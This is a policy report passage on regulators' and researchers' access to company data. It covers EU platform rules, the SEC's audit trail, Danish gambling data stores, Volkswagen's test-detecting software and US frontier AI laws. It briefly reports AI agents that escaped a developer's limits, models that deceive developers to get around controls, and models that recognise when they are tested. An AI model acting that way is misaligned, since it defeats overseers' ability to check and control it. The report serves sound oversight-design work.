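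The regulator could also choose the auditor and bill the company. The Commission already charges large platforms a yearly supervision fee, so it has a way to collect the money. It would need enough expertise to judge audit firms, and companies would have less reason to trust their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. But an auditor who wanted to be hired again would then have to satisfy the regulator instead of the company.

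## Access to platform data for researchers and regulators

Regulators and academic researchers, unlike auditors under the Digital Services Act, do not depend on the platform for a fee. The Act gives both groups ways to get data directly from the largest platforms and search engines. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority that helps enforce the Act. The coordinator in the country where a platform has its EU base decides on researchers' requests for the platform's internal data. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, held this role for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

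### Five routes

| Article | Who gets access | To what |
|---|---|---|
| 40(1) and 40(3) | The Commission or the coordinator | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of algorithms |
| 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data, for research on systemic risks |
| 40(12) | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Data that is already public on the service |
| 69 | Commission inspectors | Offices, records, computer systems and staff |
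| 72 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Databases and algorithms |

Under Article 40(1), a regulator can ask for any data it needs to check whether a platform is following the Act. Under Article 40(3), it can ask the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The two powers work best together because the regulator can use the data to check the explanation. For example, if a company says its video feed stops recommending diet videos to teenagers after a few in a row, the regulator can ask for the viewing records of a sample of teenage accounts to see whether it does.

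Article 72 lets the Commission order access to a company's databases and algorithms. The Commission can also order the company to keep documents. In January 2025, it told X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms, and asked for access to some of the interfaces X sells to business customers.

During an inspection under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, officials can enter a company's offices, copy its records, seal rooms and question staff about how the algorithms work. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission no such power over AI developers. A platform that refuses an inspection or disobeys an Article 72 order can be fined up to 1% of its yearly turnover. If it refuses an inspection, the Commission can also impose daily penalties until it complies.

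Regulators need technical expertise to understand the recommendation algorithms they gain access to. In 2023, the Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville, as part of its in-house research service. The centre's data scientists, social scientists and lawyers analyse platforms' risk assessments, test their algorithms, provide technical help with investigations and advise on researchers' access to data. The centre can't demand data or impose fines itself, since those powers belong to the Commission. Outsiders have trouble judging the quality of its work because much of it goes into confidential case files.

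### Public data and the cases against X, Meta and TikTok

A researcher who wants to know how often a false claim appears on TikTok needs thousands of videos in a form that a program can search. Article 40(12) requires platforms to give researchers this kind of access to public data, in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply directly to the platform. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the regulator can't apply for them.

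The company therefore decides who may study it, at least at first. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and long contracts that researchers must accept. Those who get access may still not receive everything users see, because platforms decide which formats, account types and older posts to include. If a platform left out live streams, for example, a researcher could conclude that a candidate's campaign was small when most of it was streamed live.

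The Commission's cases against X, Meta and TikTok over researcher access all concern public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. X's terms of service forbade researchers to collect public data themselves, for instance by scraping web pages, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The rest of the fine was for misleading blue check marks and a faulty archive of advertisements.

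The decision also required X to submit an action plan for researcher access and the advertising archive. The Commission approved the plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is also asking the EU's General Court to overturn the fine, and the United States has announced it will support X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A ruling may take years. The same court did not decide a 2024 challenge by the porn site Stripchat until October 2026, as Peers notes.

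The Commission opened its cases against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in April 2024. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that both had set up burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Neither company had paid a fine for this by 9 December 2026. *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) puts all fines under the Act at €870 million, 86% of it imposed on the online marketplaces AliExpress and Temu. The remaining €120 million matches X's fine. A platform can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change its practices.

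Researchers have also sought data through the courts. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) cites a German court decision ordering X to share data with researchers, which X challenged. Peers writes that the case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act in court. If they can, a research group could sue without waiting for the Commission to act.

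### One request for internal data

Some questions need data that the public can't see, such as what a platform recommended to each user. Vetted researchers have been able to request such data under Article 40(4) since 29 October 2025, when *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) entered into force. Its preamble gives examples of what they could request, including individual users' viewing histories and the results of tests of new features.

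In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first requests. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that were public but hard to collect, and for non-public data such as reported content and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

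The research team applied through the Commission's online portal on 28 October 2025, the day it opened. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or the platform's. The team chose the Dutch coordinator, which assessed the application but gave only an opinion. The Irish regulator made the decision under Irish law because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland.

The coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether the application meets seven criteria. The refusal arrived on 19 February 2026, around the deadline for a decision.

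| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Not proved |
| Independence from commercial interests | Not explained in enough detail |
| Disclosure of funding | No objection |
| Data security and confidentiality | Not sufficiently proved |
| Data and time frames necessary and proportionate | Not sufficiently justified |
| Research on systemic risks in the EU | No objection |
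| Free publication of results | Unclear what they would publish, given data protection |

The team failed the first criterion even though its members worked full-time at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and say they applied too early, before the regulators had published detailed guidance. They now see an application as a legal procedure and think a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff should prepare it together. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so the team's experience is a bad sign for less well-prepared applicants.

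#### What happens after approval

If the regulator had approved the request, it would have sent TikTok a formal demand, called a reasoned request, specifying the data, the deadline and the means of access. TikTok would then have had 15 days to ask for changes. A platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has another 15 days to decide. The regulation provides for mediation if the two still disagree.

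The regulator also decides how the researchers get the data:

- **Transfer.** The platform sends the data to the researchers, who store it on their own systems. This might suit a list of public posts.
- **Interface.** The researchers' software sends queries to an API and receives the results. This is useful for data that changes every day.
- **Secure environment.** The researchers analyse the data inside a controlled system and take out only their results. The reported content from TikTok might require this, since it could identify the people involved.

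The platform must supply documentation with the data, such as a codebook that explains each field. Without one, researchers could mistake a count of views for a count of viewers. They may use the data only for the approved purpose and must publish their results free of charge within a reasonable time after finishing.

Even if everyone meets these deadlines, an application the platform objects to takes nearly five months, plus the time the platform needs to provide the data. That may be acceptable for a study of a past election, but a researcher who notices signs of manipulation during a campaign would get the data long after the vote.

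### The first year

Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026, according to a Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). No researcher had yet obtained any data, almost seven months after the new route opened. The official said that national regulators were getting closer to granting access. The Commission and several coordinators met with platforms on 19 May to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

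At least one group may have gained access since then. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote in September that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch had applied in the first week to find out how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary. Google has these figures and news publishers don't, so this is the kind of question vetted access should help to answer.

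Some of the delay comes from the procedure being new, and better guidance should reduce it, but other causes will last longer. Most of the work falls on one regulator in Ireland, and Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that every incomplete application adds to its queue. *Research Opportunities and Challenges* describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding, and funding to get through the application process.

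Researchers must also justify a request for data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners* (2026) cites work arguing that researchers may not know enough about a platform's records to specify what they need. To help with this, the regulation requires platforms to publish an overview of their data, but it doesn't settle which categories they must make available or define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit the missing definition by taking the word to mean ready-made, anonymised statistics. On that reading, TikTok could have refused to share its internal guidelines because they are documents. *Puppets or partners* proposes a mandatory minimum list of data, which would also make refusals easier to challenge.

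Vetted researchers have an important advantage over the investigators at OpenAI, who had to negotiate their questions with the company. Vetted researchers write their own questions, and a public authority decides whether those questions qualify. But no one has to act on the answers, though the Commission can use a published study in an investigation.

### A database that platforms fill automatically

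Researchers can use the DSA Transparency Database, a public database run by the European Commission, without applying for access. When a platform removes a post, hides it or suspends an account, it must usually send the user a "statement of reasons". All but the smallest online platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to the database. Large platforms do this automatically through an API. The European Commission (2025) describes the reporting as "almost real-time" and offers researchers a dashboard, an API and free software for analysing the records.

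Each record has the same fields, including the type of restriction, the legal or contractual reason for it, the kind of content, the relevant dates, and whether software found the content or made the decision. A researcher can therefore compare, for example, how long two platforms took to remove content they classified as hate speech.

In the database's first 100 days, from September 2023, eight large social media platforms submitted 353 million records. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared all of them with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a notable share of the data was inconsistent, with X's the worst. They also found that the database's structure did not fully suit what the platforms had to report, and that the platforms followed it only partly. The Commission has since changed the categories to match those in the transparency reports, which makes such comparisons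 easier but complicates comparisons with older records.

Platforms can use the same reporting format and still classify content differently. If one platform files insults under hate speech and another files them under a general breach of its terms, the second will appear to have less hate speech. The records also don't include the posts, so the database can't be used to check whether a removal was justified. To find missing records, an outsider would have to collect the statements platforms sent to users and look for the matching entries, much as an inspector could do with rejection emails from a recruitment agent.

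### Chatbots and AI search

These rules apply only to services the Commission has designated. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox joined the list in August, bringing the total to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Researchers will therefore soon be able to request data from OpenAI. Because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, these requests would probably add to the Irish regulator's queue.

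ChatGPT's designation as a search engine is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the designation doesn't appear to separate search from chat, and that it remains open whether chat will be designated separately. They see an argument for covering chat anyway, because OpenAI must assess the risks of its service's "related systems". Until someone settles this, a researcher studying which news sites ChatGPT cites has a stronger claim to data than one studying how it responds to users in distress.

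The right to public data may be of limited use for studying chatbots, because usually only the person who asked the question sees ChatGPT's answer, whereas everyone can see a post on X. Researchers can ask ChatGPT their own questions, but OpenAI's terms have forbidden customers to extract answers automatically. The Commission objected to a similar ban at X. Vetted access is more promising, because a researcher could request data on how often the search function cites each news site, without reading anyone's conversations.

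The Act can also cover AI features that are part of a designated service, such as AI Overviews in Google Search. The Commission has said that large AI models could be covered if they are built into such a service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed its chatbot, Grok. A separate chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude is outside these rules unless the Commission designates it.

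### Privacy and trade secrets

In a well-known case of researcher access going wrong, a University of Cambridge researcher used a quiz app in 2014 to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. When the European Commission criticised TikTok over researcher access in 2025, the company replied that relaxing its safeguards could bring the Digital Services Act (DSA) into conflict with EU data protection law.

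The vetted-researcher procedure addresses most of what went wrong in 2014. A regulator now checks researchers' independence, security and purpose before they see any data, and can end their access if they no longer meet the conditions, as Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* points out. Answering a formal request also fulfils a platform's legal duty, which is one of the grounds for sharing personal data under data protection law. Removing names isn't always enough, because someone's viewing history can reveal who they are. A secure environment protects such data better than transferring it to researchers.

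These safeguards make research harder to check, because other scientists can't repeat an analysis if they can't see the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive studies may need new forms of peer review. A secure environment run by the platform could also let the company see which queries researchers run and infer what they suspect. An independent operator would avoid this problem.

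The trade-secret objection is weaker here than for AI models, because most requests concern what a platform did to its users. For example, knowing how many people clicked through from AI Overviews doesn't enable anyone to rebuild Google Search. A request for the ranking formula would be more sensitive, but according to the Act's preamble, a platform's commercial interests should not lead to the refusal of data necessary for the research. The platform can propose another way of answering the question, such as letting researchers test the formula without copying it. The regulator makes the final decision and would need enough technical knowledge to recognise when the alternative leaves out the data that matters.

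## Permanent data links to regulators in finance, gambling and vehicles

Stockbrokers, online casinos and carmakers rarely argue with regulators over individual data requests, because the law makes a technical connection a condition of their licence or a part of their product. Regulators also specify in advance what the records must contain. By contrast, a researcher who requests data under the Digital Services Act may wait months for an answer.

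### The Consolidated Audit Trail

A share order in the United States can pass through several brokers and exchanges in a fraction of a second. In a practice called spoofing, a dishonest trader can place large orders on one exchange, cancel them before anyone accepts, and profit from the resulting price movement on another. A single exchange may see only part of this activity.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US markets, used to collect trading data from separate sources. Brokers filled in questionnaires on blue paper, then moved to an electronic version in the late 1980s. These "blue sheets" are still in use but cover only completed trades, not the cancelled orders that spoofing depends on. Some exchanges also had their own audit trails. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining all these sources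 was slow and prone to error.

In 2012, the SEC therefore ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive an order, send it to another firm, change it, cancel it or execute it. They send text files in a fixed layout, and the SEC's rule set the deadline at 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. When a broker passes an order to an exchange, both report the transfer. The database software uses the firms' order numbers to link all the steps of an order.

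This double reporting also helps to reveal omissions. If a broker reports sending an order and the exchange doesn't report receiving it, the two firms' records won't match. A second firm's report can therefore reveal an event that a company never recorded, which a hash chain can't do.

The database became much larger and more expensive than the SEC expected:

| | SEC's expectation in 2016 | Later figures |
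|---|---|---|
| Records per trading day | 58 billion | about 611 billion in 2024 |
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | over $248 million in the first 2025 budget; about $156 million in the 2026 budget |

The overrun comes more from volume than from waste. In 2016, the SEC expected to pay about $3.80 per million records. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million. In March 2026, the SEC approved further savings, including shorter storage and less processing, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

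Privacy has been as contentious as cost. The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses and social security numbers in the same database as their trades. In 2020, the SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it let them also leave out the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals, and in January 2026 it let them delete the details they already held. The database still gives each customer a code, so a regulator can follow one person's trading across several brokers, but the regulator must ask a broker for the person's name.

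The system also faces lawsuits. A class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require it, and in February 2026 the court kept that case on hold until 15 July. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on who should pay. The SEC issued a new order in March 2026, and opponents challenged the funding model in the same court eight days later. In April, the SEC opened a review of the whole system. SIFMA, the securities firms' lobby group, wants the SEC to pay for the database from its own budget (*It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*).

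The CAT now gives regulators good access. They get linked records from the whole market soon after the trades, and they can choose what to search for without asking the firm under suspicion. The exchanges took until July 2024, twelve years after the rule, to finish the system. The SEC and FINRA can punish market manipulation, and FINRA has fined brokers for late or inaccurate reports. The system's costs are much easier to count than the manipulation it deters, which helps to explain why firms still dispute its value.

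### Denmark's gambling data store

In 2012, Denmark opened its online gambling market to private companies. An accredited testing company must certify an operator's gambling system before the operator can use it. Each operator must also set up a data store called SAFE, on a server physically separate from the gambling system, and give the Danish Gambling Authority online access to it. SAFE must be available 98.5% of the time each month, which allows about 11 hours of downtime.

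Operators fill the store, SAFE, with "Standard Records", text files whose fields the Danish Gambling Authority defines. Its reporting rules require a bet to be in SAFE within five minutes. For casino games and poker played for cash, the five minutes start when the player's session ends. For several types of game, a summary of the day's transactions must follow by 4 a.m. the next day. Operators keep records in SAFE for a year and in an archive for four more.

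Since the operator owns the store, it could alter a record before the authority downloads it. A system called Tamper Token makes later changes detectable. The Danish Ministry of Taxation's *Instructions for technical requirements* (2012) describes how it works:

1. The operator's software requests a token from the authority's server. It receives an identification number and a starting key, k₀.
2. When the first file of records is ready, the software uses k₀ and the file to calculate a code, k₁. The method, HMAC-SHA256, is a form of hashing that also takes a key.
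3. The code for each file becomes the key for the next, so kₙ = HMAC(kₙ₋₁, fileₙ).
4. The software adds each file to a zip archive that belongs to the token.
5. After about 24 hours, the operator fetches a new token and closes the old one by sending the authority the last code.
6. The authority can later download the archive, repeat the calculation from k₀ and compare the result with the code it received.

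The codes form a hash chain, so the comparison fails if the operator closes the token and later changes a 500-kroner bet to 50 kroner to reduce its tax bill. The operator still has about a day to rewrite records before it sends the last code. The token also can't reveal a bet that the operator never recorded, though the customer's payment records might.

An operator that finds faulty data must pack the corrected files under a new token, report this to the authority and leave the faulty files in place. The ministry warned that the number of errors would be a significant factor in licence renewals. Breaking the reporting rules is also a criminal offence.

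The authority can change the format for everyone at once. It published a new version in March 2012, and all operators had to switch on 1 June. An operator that missed the date risked losing the chance to exchange its one-year licence for a five-year one. The current rules have gone through eight versions since 2015. A company that wants to offer an entirely new kind of game needs approval first, and the authority then tells it what to report.

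Operators must also use a live connection to check a national register of people who have excluded themselves from gambling each time a customer logs in. For bets placed in shops, the Danish Gambling Authority (2025) lets an operator accept the customer if the register doesn't respond. A regulator with a live link to an AI service would similarly have to decide whether the service should stop or run unsupervised when the link fails.

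Denmark's scheme gives the gambling authority good access and freedom to choose what to examine, but the consequences for operators have been weaker. *Spillemyndighedens indsats over for onlinespil om penge* (2025), a report by the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, examines how the authority protected players from 2020 to 2024. The authority had issued 274 warnings, at least one to each of the 40 operators, and reported operators to the police 13 times, but it had not withdrawn a licence or changed the terms of one. Five operators had received more than ten warnings each, including repeated warnings about the same rules. Until July 2024 the authority had no fixed practice for checking whether operators had corrected the problems. It told the auditors that withdrawing a licence was a drastic step that might not have the desired effect.

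The audit office's criticism shows the limits of what such a data link can achieve, but not that the link works badly, because the office left out the technical requirements. In one case, a player lost about 3.4 million kroner in seven months. The operator had learned that the player was on sick leave with no income except sickness benefit, but did nothing effective to stop the gambling, and received a warning. The records identify players by a code, so the authority could in principle add up one person's losses, but it couldn't tell from the records alone whether the operator had done enough to help, which is a matter of judgement.

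### The diagnostic port in cars

Since the 1996 model year, essentially all new cars in California have had a standard on-board diagnostic system, under a rule that the state's air regulator, CARB, adopted in 1989. The car's computer monitors the parts that affect emissions, such as the catalyst and the oxygen sensors. When a part fails, the computer stores a fault code and turns on a "Check Engine" light. Anyone with a suitable scanner can read the code through a standard socket.

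CARB's rule uses published engineering standards to specify the connector and the meaning of the codes. The code P0420, for example, means that the catalyst is working below the required efficiency in any make of car, so an inspector can interpret it without the manufacturer's help.

California uses the system in its regular emissions inspections, called Smog Check. The pass and fail standards in the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *On-Board Diagnostic Test Reference* also address attempts to cheat. If an owner erases the fault codes just before the inspection, the system shows that its self-checks have not run since. Another standard covers modified software.

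Inspectors get immediate access to the system, and a car that fails needs repairs. But inspectors see only the faults that the manufacturer's software is written to detect. The safeguards against cheating mainly target owners.

#### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software checked inputs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It fully activated the emissions controls only during tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

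The diagnostic port gave inspectors no useful warning because the system was designed to detect faulty parts, and these parts were working as programmed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had two further checks on cars already in use, a testing programme run by the manufacturers and its own laboratory tests, but neither had indicated a problem. The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year.

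The researchers who exposed the cheating were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict limits, and assumed that American models already did. It hired a research centre at West Virginia University. In spring 2013, according to the centre's timeline (CAFEE, 2019), its engineers tested three cars in a laboratory and on the road with portable measuring equipment on board.

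The two Volkswagens passed their emissions tests in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allows, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). This gave the regulators a specific discrepancy for Volkswagen to explain. It did not prove that the company had cheated, since a fault or unusual driving conditions could also raise emissions.

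The researchers delivered their report in May 2014, and in December Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall, which did not solve the problem. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate. The regulators made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The company's engineers admitted to the software on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, plus billions more in settlements.

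On 25 September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add screening for software that detects emissions tests. It would no longer rely only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). The EU, which had already been preparing road tests, made them compulsory for new car models from September 2017. Software can recognise a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers much more easily than an ordinary drive through traffic.

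The West Virginia engineers had access that auditors of AI companies often lack. They tested cars that anyone could buy or rent, on roads they chose themselves. They had no power to punish Volkswagen, but regulators who could keep its cars off the market acted on their findings.

### What the three industries share, and where AI differs

Brokers, betting companies and carmakers report predefined types of events. Two competent engineers will usually agree on whether a broker cancelled an order, a customer bet 500 kroner or a catalytic converter fell below its required efficiency. Regulators can therefore compare companies and write software that searches for suspicious patterns.

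The regulator can also impose the format. Danish operators don't choose which bets to report, whereas the draft standard for AI logs lets each company choose which events to record. Companies have reason to report correctly, since bad data can lead to a fine, a failed inspection or trouble renewing a licence.

AI outputs have no comparable vocabulary. A chatbot can give the same explanation of how to open a lock to a tenant who has lost a key and to a burglar. To report "harmful answers" to a regulator, a company would have to decide which answers were harmful, usually with the help of another AI model. The regulator would receive these judgements in a standard format but would still have to check them. If the company sent the conversations themselves, the regulator would not have to rely on its judgements, but conversations can reveal far more about a person than share orders do, and the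 SEC has already removed customers' names from share order data.

AI systems also change faster than most reporting rules. Danish operators had less than three months to adopt the new format in 2012, and an AI company may change its model, instructions and filters many times in that period. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how detailed EU rules for sharing environmental data, adopted in 2007 with fixed datasets in mind, later clashed with sensors that send measurements continuously, and that the Netherlands had to build expensive software to connect its air-quality systems.

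Waiting for AI to settle down also has a drawback. Faveri and colleagues also find that incompatible systems are much harder to connect once they are established. In 1865, twenty countries avoided this problem by agreeing on common telegraph standards while the network was still growing. A regulator could start with a short list of AI events that are easy to define, and revise the list regularly, as Denmark does with its gambling records.

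### What AI companies could report automatically

The most suitable events concern the system and the company rather than the meaning of an answer. For example, a regulator could define the following records:

| Record | When the company would send it | Who might hold evidence to compare it with | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | A new model, set of instructions or tool goes into use | Business customers, or an attestation report from the hardware | Whether the new version is more dangerous |
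| Safeguard status | Someone changes a filter or monitoring system or switches it off, or it fails | Evaluators inside the company | Whether the safeguard works when it is on |
| Computing use | Once a day, for each large training run | The cloud provider | What the model learned |
| Serious incident | Within a fixed time after discovery | Victims, users and other companies | Incidents that nobody noticed |

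Incidents are the hardest of these to define. "The agent accessed a computer outside its permitted network" is fairly clear, but establishing that "the chatbot seriously harmed a user's mental health" requires an investigation. A regulator could begin with the clearer kinds of incident and leave the rest to written reports.

Even a company that made 50 reportable changes a day would send only about 18,000 records a year, so it would not have the CAT's problems with volume. It could keep the detailed records in its own store and send the regulator a code each day, as in Denmark. This would reduce the need for a central database of confidential information. The regulator would still have to protect any live data on safeguards, because an attacker could use it to find out when a filter is off.

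Computing use is the best candidate for double reporting. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can report the same use separately, and an undeclared training run would show up as a mismatch between the two reports. The method is weaker for a company that owns its data centres, since both reports would come from the same company.

Automatic reports could also make other forms of oversight more useful. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration, and periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. They also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. With a version record, findings could lapse on the day a company replaced the model that an auditor had tested.

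The regulator would need staff to act on the records. Danish operators received repeated warnings about the same rules even though the authority had daily access to their data. Before adding a field to the format, a regulator could decide who will read it and what they will do if the value shows a problem, so that companies don't produce records that nobody uses.

A status report can also be accurate but misleading. A filter may be on and still miss most dangerous requests, just as the parts in the Volkswagens worked while the cars polluted. Since some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, regulators would also need to compare the reports with how the system behaves in ordinary use.

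## Laws and bills that tie deployment to outside access

A Danish betting company can't take bets unless the gambling authority can access its records, and a carmaker can't sell a car in the United States without an EPA certificate. No American law yet makes the release of a frontier AI model depend on outside access in this way. Three states have passed weaker rules, and bills in Congress and California would add stronger ones.

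### Forms of condition

A condition of deployment is a requirement that a company must meet before it may offer or use a system, or to keep the system in use. The table lists these conditions from strictest to loosest.

| Form | What the company must do | If it refuses access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Get a regulator's approval for each product | It can't release the product | New medicines |
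| Certificate before sale | Show that the product meets a standard | It can't sell the product | New cars in the United States |
| Continuing duty backed by withdrawal | Keep meeting the rules after release | The regulator can take the product off the market | General-purpose models under the EU's AI Act |
| Purchasing requirement | Show evidence to a particular buyer | It loses that buyer but can sell to others | US government cloud services |
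| Insurance requirement | Hold cover against harm to others | No insurer covers it, or the premium rises | Car insurance |
| Public pledge | Keep a promise | It may get bad publicity | The White House accord of 2026 |

Under a licence, the company and its customers wait while the regulator examines the model. If the examination takes six months, the model stays off the market for six months. Under a continuing duty, people use the model during the examination, so the regulator may find a fault only after it has done harm.

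The buyer's share of the market limits how strong a purchasing requirement can be. An insurance requirement would let insurers decide what to inspect. They would have their own money at stake, but they would lack a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. None of the laws and bills below relies on insurance.

OpenAI has proposed a compulsory pre-release test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI-testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the proposal, points out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could go ahead with the release.

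### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them, but they don't have to involve any outsiders. According to Center Forward (2026), the law also protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports.

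SB 53 imposes a continuing duty enforced by fines rather than withdrawal, and no official can use it to stop a release. Eastgate Software's *U.S. AI Regulations in 2026* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million and the deadline for incident reports as 15 days.

Supporters see this restraint as deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government can check their claims. But checking requires evaluators, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

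New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach from 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds the same pattern more widely, with the strictest bills failing and those that resembled existing industry practice becoming law.

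Illinois has since gone further on audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Like SB 53, it requires companies to publish a report before deploying a new or modified model.

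These auditors will have few agreed standards to work from. The Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bill's wording, names only one generally recognised framework for AI risk, NIST's, which is voluntary. The gap between audits is another weakness, because a company that releases a model every two months could release six in that time.

#### Why the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside SB 53

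SB 53 requires a report only after a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

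A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage (The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* cites the same figures).

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported an injury or damage close to $1 billion, so deception is the remaining possible ground for requiring a report. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely ignored its limits, and about whether their behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. Goyal and colleagues treat the attack as outside the reporting duty. *ASSURE Act* (2026), the official page from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office for a bill to amend SB 53, calls the question "unclear" and adds that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

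#### Licensing the auditors

California has also begun to regulate auditors. In September 2026, its governor signed a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which are firms that review AI systems for safety risks. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the framework as the country's first. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for these firms. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing, and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027.

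These laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor, but they could make a later requirement workable, since companies can't comply if no qualified firm exists.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. In September, Semafor reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing their own AI safety bill.

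The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 53 and sorts developers by their size over the previous three years.

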